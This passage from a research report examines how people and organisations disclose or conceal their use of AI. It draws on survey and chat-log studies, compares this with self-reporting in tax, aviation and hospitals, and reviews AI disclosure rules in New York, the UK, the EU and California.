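Results from other campuses do not all fit Chicago's. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) found that 83 per cent of surveyed Middlebury College students said they used AI during the semester, so adding Chicago's 30 points would put use above 100 per cent. In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), 75 per cent of computing and engineering students admitted using it at least occasionally for homework. Only half thought that three-quarters or more of their peers used it, so the other half guessed below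 the reported rate. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026), a very small US study, did find a gap like Chicago's for graded assignments. The 30-point gap therefore cannot be used to correct surveys from other universities, let alone from offices.

### Coin tosses and usage logs

Survey researchers have another way to protect honest answers, which Imas also mentions: they hide each answer behind a random device. In the simplest version, every student tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth, so a yes gives nobody away. If π is the share who use AI and y is the share who answer yes, then

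y = ½ + π/2

and so π = 2y − 1. In Chicago, 80 per cent would answer yes if 60 per cent used AI, and 95 per cent if 90 per cent did. The coin adds noise. With 338 students, the margin of error around an estimate of 60 per cent would grow from about 5 to about 9 percentage points, which is still small enough to tell the two apart.

Imas says the method works less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that techniques for sensitive questions can confuse respondents or make the subject seem more sensitive.

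Usage logs don't depend on self-reports, and a few studies have compared the two. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants reported what they used chatbots for and then donated their chat histories, which the researchers sorted by the role the AI had played. Only 12 of 52 participants correctly named their most frequent use. They especially underestimated how often they asked for answers to subjective, personal questions, which the researchers call using the AI as an oracle. After seeing the analysis of their chats, 92 per cent agreed that it was accurate, so many of the wrong answers probably came from poor memory rather than deceit.

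Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the answers of 24 people with the chat histories of 24 donors, without linking the two sets. Reported and logged frequency of use roughly agreed, but people reported writing paragraph-length prompts far more often than the logs showed. They also typically named two kinds of task, while the logs contained four.

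People seem able to remember roughly how much they use AI but not what they use it for, which detailed rules such as that of the *American Journal of Political Science* require them to disclose. A form that people fill in while they work would probably be more accurate than one they fill in at submission. Neither study provides much evidence about concealment, because people with something to hide are unlikely to donate their chats.

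In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked paid survey-takers on two online platforms whether they had used AI to fill in the survey, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay, which is a small safe harbour. Nobody on Prolific said yes, but 38.8 per cent on Amazon's MTurk did. Software that watched for copying and pasting had already flagged 89.5 per cent of those who said yes, so a promise can draw out admissions that match the software's record. The question also found some users the software had missed, though a yes is not certain proof, since some people may have clicked at random.

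Logs also miss some AI use. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tracks ChatGPT use through browsing records and probably understates it, because the records cover only websites opened on home computers. An employer's logs cover the company's own AI tools but miss personal accounts on phones, where shadow AI use is likely to occur.

### Freelancers who wait for the question

Freelancers rarely work under a formal AI rule, so they show what people do when nobody has told them to disclose. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 of them and sorted their habits into five types:

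| What the freelancer does | Number of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses only if the client asks | 16 | 39% |
| Discloses with reassurance that a person made the decisions | 9 | 22% |
| Decides case by case | 8 | 20% |
| Volunteers it fully | 5 | 12% |
| Does not disclose | 3 | 7% |

Most workers who did not tell clients they used AI thought that raising the subject would be unnecessary or awkward, and were not afraid of the client's reaction. Many also assumed that clients already knew. Nearly two-thirds of workers believed that clients could usually spot AI use in the finished work, but clients rated their own ability to do so only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale.

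In surveys of 100 freelancers and 145 clients, 26 per cent of the clients expected freelancers to disclose their AI use without being asked, and 9 per cent of the freelancers said they would.

A disclosure rule might work for the 16 people who disclose only if asked, simply because they would then be asked. That would make such a rule considerably more useful than the low compliance in Canada's Federal Court suggests, though a notice on a website barely counts as asking. The publishing figures fit this explanation, since journals that ask authors at submission get more disclosures than those that rely on a line in the paper. However, the interviews record only what people say they do, and someone who tells a researcher that she would answer honestly might not do so when a client could cancel the contract.

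Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, collected 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in their own professional networks. Some respondents were proud of what they had made with AI but reluctant to disclose that they had used it, and some would tell colleagues but not clients.

### Declarations with coursework

Students face a disclosure rule more often than freelancers do, and the person who reads their declaration also grades their work. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) describes a course at the Politecnico di Milano with unusually good conditions for honesty. The teachers demonstrated AI research tools in class, made experimenting with them part of the curriculum, and told students they could use the tools as long as they reported it in a journal. Some journals were highly detailed and others were generic.

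The study treats the journals as a record of what students consider acceptable to admit in assessed work, not of everything they did. A student who files a journal may have left out an essay that a chatbot wrote. To calculate a disclosure rate, the university would have to compare the journals with an anonymous survey that uses the coin toss, or with chat histories from a random sample of students.

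For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly described hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight felt comfortable telling close friends or people who used AI openly. Many felt guilty about hiding it, but the guilt did not lead them to disclose it.

Students who hide their AI use may have judged the risk correctly. *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure*, from the University of Economics – Varna, summarises a 2025 study by Vetter and colleagues at several US institutions, in which students who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations from teachers than students who hid it. Disclosure may have prompted the accusations, or the students who disclosed may have used AI more heavily. Either way, students who hear about the accusations from classmates have a reason not to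 disclose.

Some students also don't know how to comply. At Middlebury, 19 per cent found the AI rules in their courses unclear, and only 31 per cent knew how to cite AI properly. A university could fix the citation problem with a page of examples.

### Does a rule, or an unclear one, make people hide more?

The best evidence on this comes from the last stage of the freelancer study, in which Hwang and colleagues showed 100 other freelancers AI policies that clients had written. Each freelancer read one policy of each of five types, from a ban to full automation, so differences between types can't be due to different people reading them.

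Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it more. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers to report any violation, but freelancers often took the ban as a reason to stay silent, since disclosure would only confirm the misconduct. This directly supports the claim that a rule can cause concealment, though the rule is a ban rather than a disclosure requirement and the behaviour is hypothetical. Under policies that allowed AI for some tasks, about half of the freelancers thought they had to volunteer their use, while most clients thought it unnecessary. Vague wording, such as telling workers to use AI "with common sense", left them to guess.

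Contractor and Reyes also asked students about hypothetical policies, and students rated themselves 39 percentage points less likely to use AI under an explicit ban than with no restrictions. In the randomised trial at the machine learning conference ICML, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only 13 points. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is a reason to discount people's predictions about their own compliance.

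Studies of real policies are cross-sectional, meaning they compare people at one moment. Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, surveyed 546 students at Chinese universities. Students who were less certain of the rules feared judgement more, and those who feared judgement more were less willing to disclose. In 22 follow-up interviews, students linked vague policies to caution about what they revealed.

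Clearer rules may therefore help, but Du and He measured how uncertain each student felt, not the policies themselves. Two students under the same policy can give different answers, and an anxious student may find any rule unclear. A companion survey, *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026), has the same problem. It asked students how ambiguous their university's policies were and whether they intended to conceal their AI use in coursework. Both surveys also measured intentions without checking students' assignments.

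None of the workplace surveys in the table compares employers that have a disclosure rule with employers that don't. Such a comparison should be possible, because CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that most companies still have no official AI policy. The Melbourne researchers asked about both governance and hidden use. They report that employees whose organisations had more AI governance, such as policies and monitoring, used AI slightly less often and checked its output slightly more, but not whether these employees hid their AI use less.

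The researchers also found that 63 per cent of employees with AI training reported careless or inappropriate use, against 46 per cent of those without. The difference remained after they controlled for how often people used AI. Trained staff may recognise more of their own conduct as inappropriate, or may have trusted AI more before the training, so this cross-sectional result is weak evidence that training makes people careless.

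If a survey found more hidden AI use in companies with a disclosure rule, the rule might not be the cause. An employer may have written the rule because it had discovered hidden use. Banks and law firms may have both stricter rules and staff with more to lose by admitting they use AI.

The rule would also change what counts as hiding. Suppose 100 people in an office without a rule use AI. Thirty mention it, 50 don't think to mention it, and 20 deliberately keep it quiet. The employer then requires users to fill in a form, and 50 do. The other 50 are now breaking a rule, and all of them may tell a survey that they hide their AI use. The share who admit hiding it would then rise from 20 to 50 per cent, even though the manager hears from 50 users instead of 30.

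A survey could ask people what they did with their last piece of AI-assisted work and whether their manager knew, without using the word "hide". Researchers could ask this before and after an employer adopts a rule, and compare the answers with those of workers elsewhere. The results would still depend on honest answers, which people might be less willing to give, even to a stranger, after a new rule.

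## Evidence from tax, aviation and medical reporting

Tax agencies, airlines and hospitals have relied for decades on people to report their own income and mistakes. Their records show how much more honestly people report when an overseer can check the report against another source, and how promises of leniency affect reporting. Experiments on conflicts of interest test whether people behave worse after disclosing something.

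### Income that somebody else reports

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, hears about some kinds of income from other people. Employers report wages and withhold tax before the worker gets the money. Banks report interest but usually withhold nothing. Nobody may report what a plumber earns from private customers. IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) sorts income by how much of this outside information exists:

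| Outside information | Main kinds of income | Share misreported, 2014–16 | Tax underreported, 2022 projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with tax withheld | wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Substantial | pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Some | capital gains, partnerships | 15% | $71 billion |
| Little or none | sole proprietors, rents, farms | 55% | $179 billion |

The share misreported is the income people left out, minus any they overstated, divided by what they should have reported. The 2022 projections assume that people report income as honestly as they did in 2014–16. The IRS should have updated the projections in autumn 2025, but Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the update is late. It had still not appeared in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion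 Estimate as Latest*.

Outside reporting can't explain the whole difference between 1 and 55 per cent, because sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses on their own, also have harder accounts to keep. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) examined audits from 2014 and 2015 and found that 65 per cent of sole proprietors had understated their business income, by about $13,500 on average, and 7.5 per cent had overstated it. Presumably the overstatements were mistakes, and so were some of the understatements. The IRS can't say how much of the total is deliberate, and overseers have the same difficulty telling whether a missing AI disclosure is deliberate.

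An experiment in Denmark gives firmer evidence that outside information matters. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) had the tax authority thoroughly audit a random half of a sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party had also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties had reported, presumably because people already declared nearly all of it.

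This fits the disclosure condition in the model of creators and platforms, where disclosing pays better even with no penalty if exposure is certain.

### What firms did when the tax office had the figures

Outside information is much less useful if the overseer can't act on it. In 2011, Ecuador's tax authority began systematically comparing firms' tax returns with records from their customers, banks and credit card companies. It sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that seemed to have reported too little revenue. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that only 10 to 20 per cent of the firms filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms didn't respond, and legal constraints limited the authority's power to prosecute them.

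Firms that did respond reported about as much as they thought the authority knew. Some notices gave the revenue figure that the authority had calculated. Of the firms that corrected their returns after such a notice, 36 per cent entered exactly that figure, and the group as a whole added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. Firms whose notice gave no figure added only 36 cents.

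The firms then raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm that admitted to another $100,000 in revenue therefore reported only about $4,000 more taxable profit. The tax authority had few outside records of costs, and firms most often put the increase under "Other Administrative Costs".

An employer who relies on usage logs should expect something similar. Staff who know that the company chatbot logs their use will admit to using it, and some will move the rest of their AI use to personal accounts on their phones. The employer would see more disclosures but might learn little more about which memos to check.

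### AI use as cash income

Most AI use today is like a plumber's cash income, because no third party reports it. Chatbot companies don't send courts or journals lists of their users, and lawyers would have good reasons to object if they did. An employer's logs are closer to a bank's report on interest, but they show that someone opened a chat, not whether any of it ended up in the finished work. AI use is also harder to define than a wage. Employer and worker both know the amount of a wage, whereas two honest people can disagree about whether AI "drafted" a paragraph.

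Citations are much more like wages, because a clerk can check each one against a legal database without relying on the lawyer's word. A court can therefore check the statement that lawyers make in Ontario's certificate, but it mostly can't check the statements required by a rule about AI use.

Tax agencies can also measure misreporting without a third party. The IRS estimates its misreporting rates by auditing a random sample of returns, including those that look fine. These audits miss some errors, as random audits of court filings or journal papers probably would. According to GAO, the auditors' findings implied that individuals underreported $145 billion in tax a year, and the IRS raised this to $278 billion to allow for what a typical auditor misses. For sole proprietors, the adjustment raised the figure from $34 billion to $80 billion. The 55 per cent in the table therefore depends heavily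 on a statistical correction, which IRS officials concede could be too high or too low.

Delay is another problem. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014–16 in October 2022. An equally slow audit of AI errors would cover models that hardly anyone still used.

### How NASA handles pilots' mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape on the approach to an airport near Washington. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to pass the information to other airlines. That December, a TWA jet crashed on the same approach, killing everyone on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US flying, set up a reporting programme the following May. In April 1976, it handed the reports over to NASA, which can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

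The result, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, still works this way. The FAA pays for it and grants the protection from penalties, and NASA receives the reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, dispatcher or member of the cabin crew sends a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts, themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
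3. They choose some reports for fuller analysis and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. They remove all identifying details. The top part of the form, with the name, address and date, goes back to the reporter as proof of having filed.
5. They add the coded report to a public database and destroy the original.

The reports are confidential but not anonymous, since NASA keeps each reporter's name long enough to ask what happened. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

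Reporters get two kinds of protection. Under a federal regulation that NASA (2016) quotes, the FAA may not use the reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement. Information about accidents and crimes is the exception. The other protection applies when the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way. It can still rule that the pilot broke a regulation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

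- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake has a strong reason to file at once and get the returned strip of paper, but the waiver offers little to a pilot who is sure that nobody saw. The safe harbour therefore works best where exposure is already fairly likely, and hidden AI use is seldom likely to be exposed.

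The first condition also denies protection to people who know the rule and choose to hide their AI use, which is the main concern of AI disclosure rules. A rule like the FAA's would protect a lawyer who discovered after filing that a chatbot had invented a case, because her mistake was inadvertent, provided she reported it promptly. The Orlando judge's ten days for withdrawing earlier documents is a small step in that direction.

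### Two million reports and no denominator

By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports. It received about 400 a month in its first years and 8,841 a month in 2023. The reports had led to 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" on pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway.

These figures show that a safe harbour can keep people reporting for almost 50 years. They don't show what share of mistakes people report, because there is no independent count of the mistakes. The growth may reflect more flying, easier online forms or more trust. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the number of reports as statistically valid, and the same caution applies to counts of AI disclosures.

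Reports are also expensive to read. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director said that funding had been flat since 1997, and only 20 per cent of reports were fully processed. A court that received thousands of honest AI declarations would face the same problem with fewer experts.

The main obstacle to copying NASA's system in court is that NASA removes the identifying details a judge would want most. Pilots report freely because nobody can trace the reports back to them, but this also means the FAA can't use the reports to decide which pilots to watch. A judge needs to know which brief to check. A safe harbour that covers only official sanctions, like the Federal Court of Canada's promise of no adverse inference, would also not remove any part of the disclosure penalty that comes from colleagues and clients. Confidentiality would remove that part, but the overseer would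 then no longer know which work used AI.

An AI version could still find out how mistakes happen, as the aviation system does. A bar association could collect fabricated citations that lawyers caught before filing, remove the names, and publish which tools and questions produced the citations. NASA has already used a similar design outside aviation, in a reporting scheme for US railroads.

Some airlines also combine reports with data that pilots can't edit. They analyse recordings from routine flights, and many encourage a pilot to write a report when the recording may have triggered an alert. An employer could use AI logs in the same way. The log would show that an analyst had used a chatbot while working on a memo, and she would explain what she had used it for.

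### Errors that hospital staff do not report

Hospitals can estimate how often incidents go unreported, a figure that aviation lacks. Reviewers can read patients' records for harm caused by treatment, then check whether anyone reported it.

In the best-known comparisons, incident reports covered very few of the events that harmed hospital patients. *The Incident Reporting System Does Not Detect Adverse Drug Events* (Cullen, Bates and colleagues, 1995) identified 54 injuries caused by drugs and found incident reports for three of them. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Together the methods found 393 harmful events, and voluntary reports accounted for four. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems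 Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (US health department's Office of Inspector General, 2012) put the share higher, at 14 per cent.

The Inspector General also asked hospital administrators why the reports were missing. For about three-fifths of all the harmful events, staff probably hadn't thought the event was something to report. For another quarter, staff usually reported that kind of event but hadn't this time. Much of this could have happened without any fear of punishment. A clear list of what to declare might likewise do more than a promise of leniency to get scientists to disclose that they polished their papers with a chatbot.

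Denmark's Act on Patient Safety, in force since January 2004, requires front-line staff to report harmful events and protects them from sanctions for reporting. Hospitals and regions analyse the reports, then send them without names to the national health authority. *The Danish Patient Safety Experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) counted 5,740 reports in the first twelve months.

Denmark's 5,740 first-year reports can't be compared with an earlier figure, because the country had no national system in 2003. The effect of the legal protection also can't be isolated, because the duty to report, the protection and the forms all began together. A review of Danish hospital records from before the law found harmful events in about 9 per cent of admissions. With roughly a million admissions a year, that rate implies some 90,000 events, so as a rough guess the reports covered about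 6 per cent of them. Most harm probably went unreported in the first year, despite the legal duty and protection.

Better evidence that hospitals can raise reporting comes from South Australia, where Evans and colleagues (2007) compared 10 hospital units that received a package of changes with 10 that did not. Reporting rose significantly in the units that received the package, which included training, a choice of ways to report, and more feedback on what happened to the reports. The study doesn't show which part of the package worked, but most of it made reporting easier or more worthwhile. The form that helped authors write fuller AI disclosures worked in a similar way.

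The medical comparison also has limits. Staff write a patient's chart during treatment, whether or not anything goes wrong, but there is usually no such record of how a brief or an essay was written. A nurse can also report harm caused by a colleague or a faulty pump, whereas people disclosing AI use are always reporting on themselves.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The evidence from tax, aviation and medicine concerns whether people report. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how people behave after disclosing. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another participant who had been able to study the jar closely.

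The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. Advisers who were also paid for the estimator's accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20. Advisers with that same incentive whose estimators knew about it suggested about $24.

The estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 when the incentive was secret and $14 when the adviser had no conflict. They also earned less than the estimators who didn't know about the incentive, while their advisers earned more.

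There are two likely reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel that warning listeners makes it acceptable to mislead them, which is called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found evidence for both. It also found that people were better at discounting biased advice when they could see unbiased advice beside it.

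Later experiments found exceptions to this result. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers that their client's interests came first. So the effect of disclosure depends on whether people can avoid what they would have to disclose, and on what they think their job requires.

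Unlike the advisers, AI users rarely profit from a reader's mistake. A lawyer who files an invented case may be fined whether or not she disclosed using AI. She has less reason to exaggerate, but she might still check her work less carefully because she has warned the judge. A similar reaction may explain why the designers made less effort when an inexperienced panel would learn about their AI use, although their pictures had no facts to get wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether disclosure makes people less careful in work with checkable errors.

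Researchers could fairly easily test this by giving law students a research task and a chatbot, then asking a random third to disclose their AI use, a third to certify that they had opened every case they cited, and a third to do neither. They could then look up the citations. If moral licensing matters here, the students who only disclosed would file more fabricated citations than those who did neither. Certifying should not have that effect, because the person who signs is still responsible for checking.

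## Rules that require organisations to report AI they deploy

A disclosure rule ought to be easier to enforce against a company that ranks job applicants with software, or a ministry that uses it to help decide who gets a benefit, than against a lawyer using a chatbot. The company or ministry has a legal department that reads new rules, and it keeps contracts and records that an inspector could demand. But results so far are mixed at best, largely because organisations usually decide for themselves whether a rule covers their software, and few inspectors look at those that report nothing.

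### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

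The auditor compares how often the tool favours each group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the ratio between the two rates is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), this law does not require an employer who finds a disparity to act on it.

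### How an employer can stay silent without lying

The statute covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's final rule narrowed that phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the software's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
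- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Suppose two firms buy the same résumé-scoring program. Firm A interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. Firm B doesn't need one because it averages the program's score with a manager's rating, with equal weight on each. The program may still affect the outcome nearly as much at firm B. If the manager gives almost everyone a 7 or an 8 out of 10, while the program's scores run from 2 to 10, its scores determine most of the rankings.

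Firm B's lawyers have read the rule and noted the weighting, and nobody there has lied, but an applicant who visits its careers page sees no disclosure, just as at a firm with no software. Canada's Federal Court exempts AI suggestions that a person considers and types in, which has a similar effect on lawyers.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

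These figures don't give a disclosure rate, because nobody outside the firms knows how many of them used a tool that the law covers. Compliance with the duty to post an audit could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if all 391 used one, to 100 per cent, if only the 18 that posted audits did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer broke the law. The students may also have missed some notices, since the law lets employers send them to applicants privately and the students did not apply for jobs.

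When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One firm used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. One published audit opened with a long disclaimer that, in the employer's opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

### What employers posted and what they held back

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits posted up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the city's definition. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

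Wright and colleagues counted 386 ratios in the posted results, of which only nine were below 0.8. But they report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below 0.8 in their experience. Several of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the tool.

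Employers have an incentive to withhold a bad audit result. A year of fines at the highest daily rate comes to $547,500, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. Publishing the audit gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and neither the city nor the federal government offers a safe harbour for employers who publish. The withheld audits are the closest evidence from Local Law 144 of a rule driving information underground, although they would not exist without the law.

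Posted audits can also hide a disparity because they leave out applicants with missing data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The audit must report the number of these applicants but excludes them from the ratio. If the 10 who advanced were all men and the other 30 all women, the true rates are 60 in 110 and 45 in 130, and the ratio is 0.63. This is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have concealed a ratio below four-fifths.

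### The city's own checks

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. But a candidate who never got a notice doesn't know that software rejected her, so she wouldn't know to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the main findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 audits that companies had posted, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

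The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. Even a careful review of posted audits would not have covered the employers who had posted none, and most of the uncertainty is about those employers. The department has since agreed to interview employers and to ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could help more than better paperwork, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the recruiter relies on the score.

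Illinois puts more emphasis on the outcome. Amendments in force since January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit using it in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so an employer can't comply just by publishing a discriminatory result.

### Government registers

Governments have also told their own departments to list the AI they use. The UK has had a template and a public repository for this since November 2021, as *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains. Each record describes what a tool does, how it works and how it affects decisions about citizens. Publishing records was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that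 public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months and only six in the two and a half years before that.

This is some of the better evidence that a mandate can raise disclosure, because the count was so low beforehand. It is not proof, because departments were also adopting more AI. The order alone may not have been enough. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the work, told the Open Government Partnership in its *United Kingdom digital governance story* that teams do not start sending records just because a meeting agreed they should. Her group followed the order with a plan for engaging the departments.

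Later official counts conflict. One minister told Parliament in July 2025 that public bodies had published over 70 records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In November another minister put the number at "over 36", in an answer also published by Parallel Parliament. The lower figure was probably out of date or covered fewer bodies.

Neither number measures how complete the register is, because the government doesn't know how many tools it should contain. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray said in an answer that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 evaluation of how well the published records help the public understand and trust the government's use of such tools, but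 an evaluation of published records can't identify tools that have none. The standard also covers only tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public, so, as in New York, someone inside the organisation must judge how much a tool matters.

The UK relies on funding to enforce its rule. Murray said that a team seeking funds for a covered tool must first commit to publishing a record. Official guidance is less strict. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a team that answers "no" when asked to commit must explain why, but the answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection". Teams are still asked when they have to fill in a form anyway, an approach that seems to have helped journals as well. But a team won't be asked if it uses a free chatbot or switches on an AI feature in software it already owns.

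US federal agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 inventories gave complete information about each use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. In the 2024 round, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. The office also found that reported generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Because the inventories miss an unknown share of uses, it is unclear how much of this rise comes from better reporting. The public lists also omit national security systems.

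New York City's list of its own AI tools has similar gaps. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up by the State Comptroller, which found that by April 2026 the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report what they used. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. An office that will assess those tools and take complaints from the public was due by June 2026. In August the city said it had budgeted for six positions there.

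### Europe and California

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, impose wider duties. The table lists the main ones and when each starts to apply.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the company that supplies the system, and public authorities that use it | register in an EU database; the supplier must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | 2 December 2027 |
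| EU AI Act, chatbots and similar systems | the supplier | make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | the developer | report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | developers of the most computationally demanding models | report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |

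High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help decide who gets public benefits. Their suppliers were due to start registering them in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone this. The Act will also require organisations to tell people when they use such a system to help make decisions about them, and require employers to tell staff before using one at work.

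A supplier that argues its system is not high-risk because it doesn't significantly influence decisions must still write down its reasons and register the system in the database. The European Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement in November 2025, but the Parliament and member states kept it in the May deal. The requirement closes much of the gap that New York left open. Firm B's supplier would have to state publicly that it considers the program exempt, and a regulator or rival could check that claim. A private company that only buys a high-risk system still doesn't have to register, so an applicant could look up the software but not the employers who use it.

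The EU has no data yet on how well suppliers of high-risk systems report incidents, because the duty to report has not begun. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives, starting in 2027, so it has not yet had to give a count.

A low figure in that summary will be hard to interpret. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly as one that causes death or injury or shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, so a hiring tool mistakenly rejecting thousands of people would not qualify. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, which protects developers somewhat as confidentiality protects pilots, but it doesn't waive penalties for what a report reveals. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state will have at least one source other than the companies.

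### Asking the system what it is

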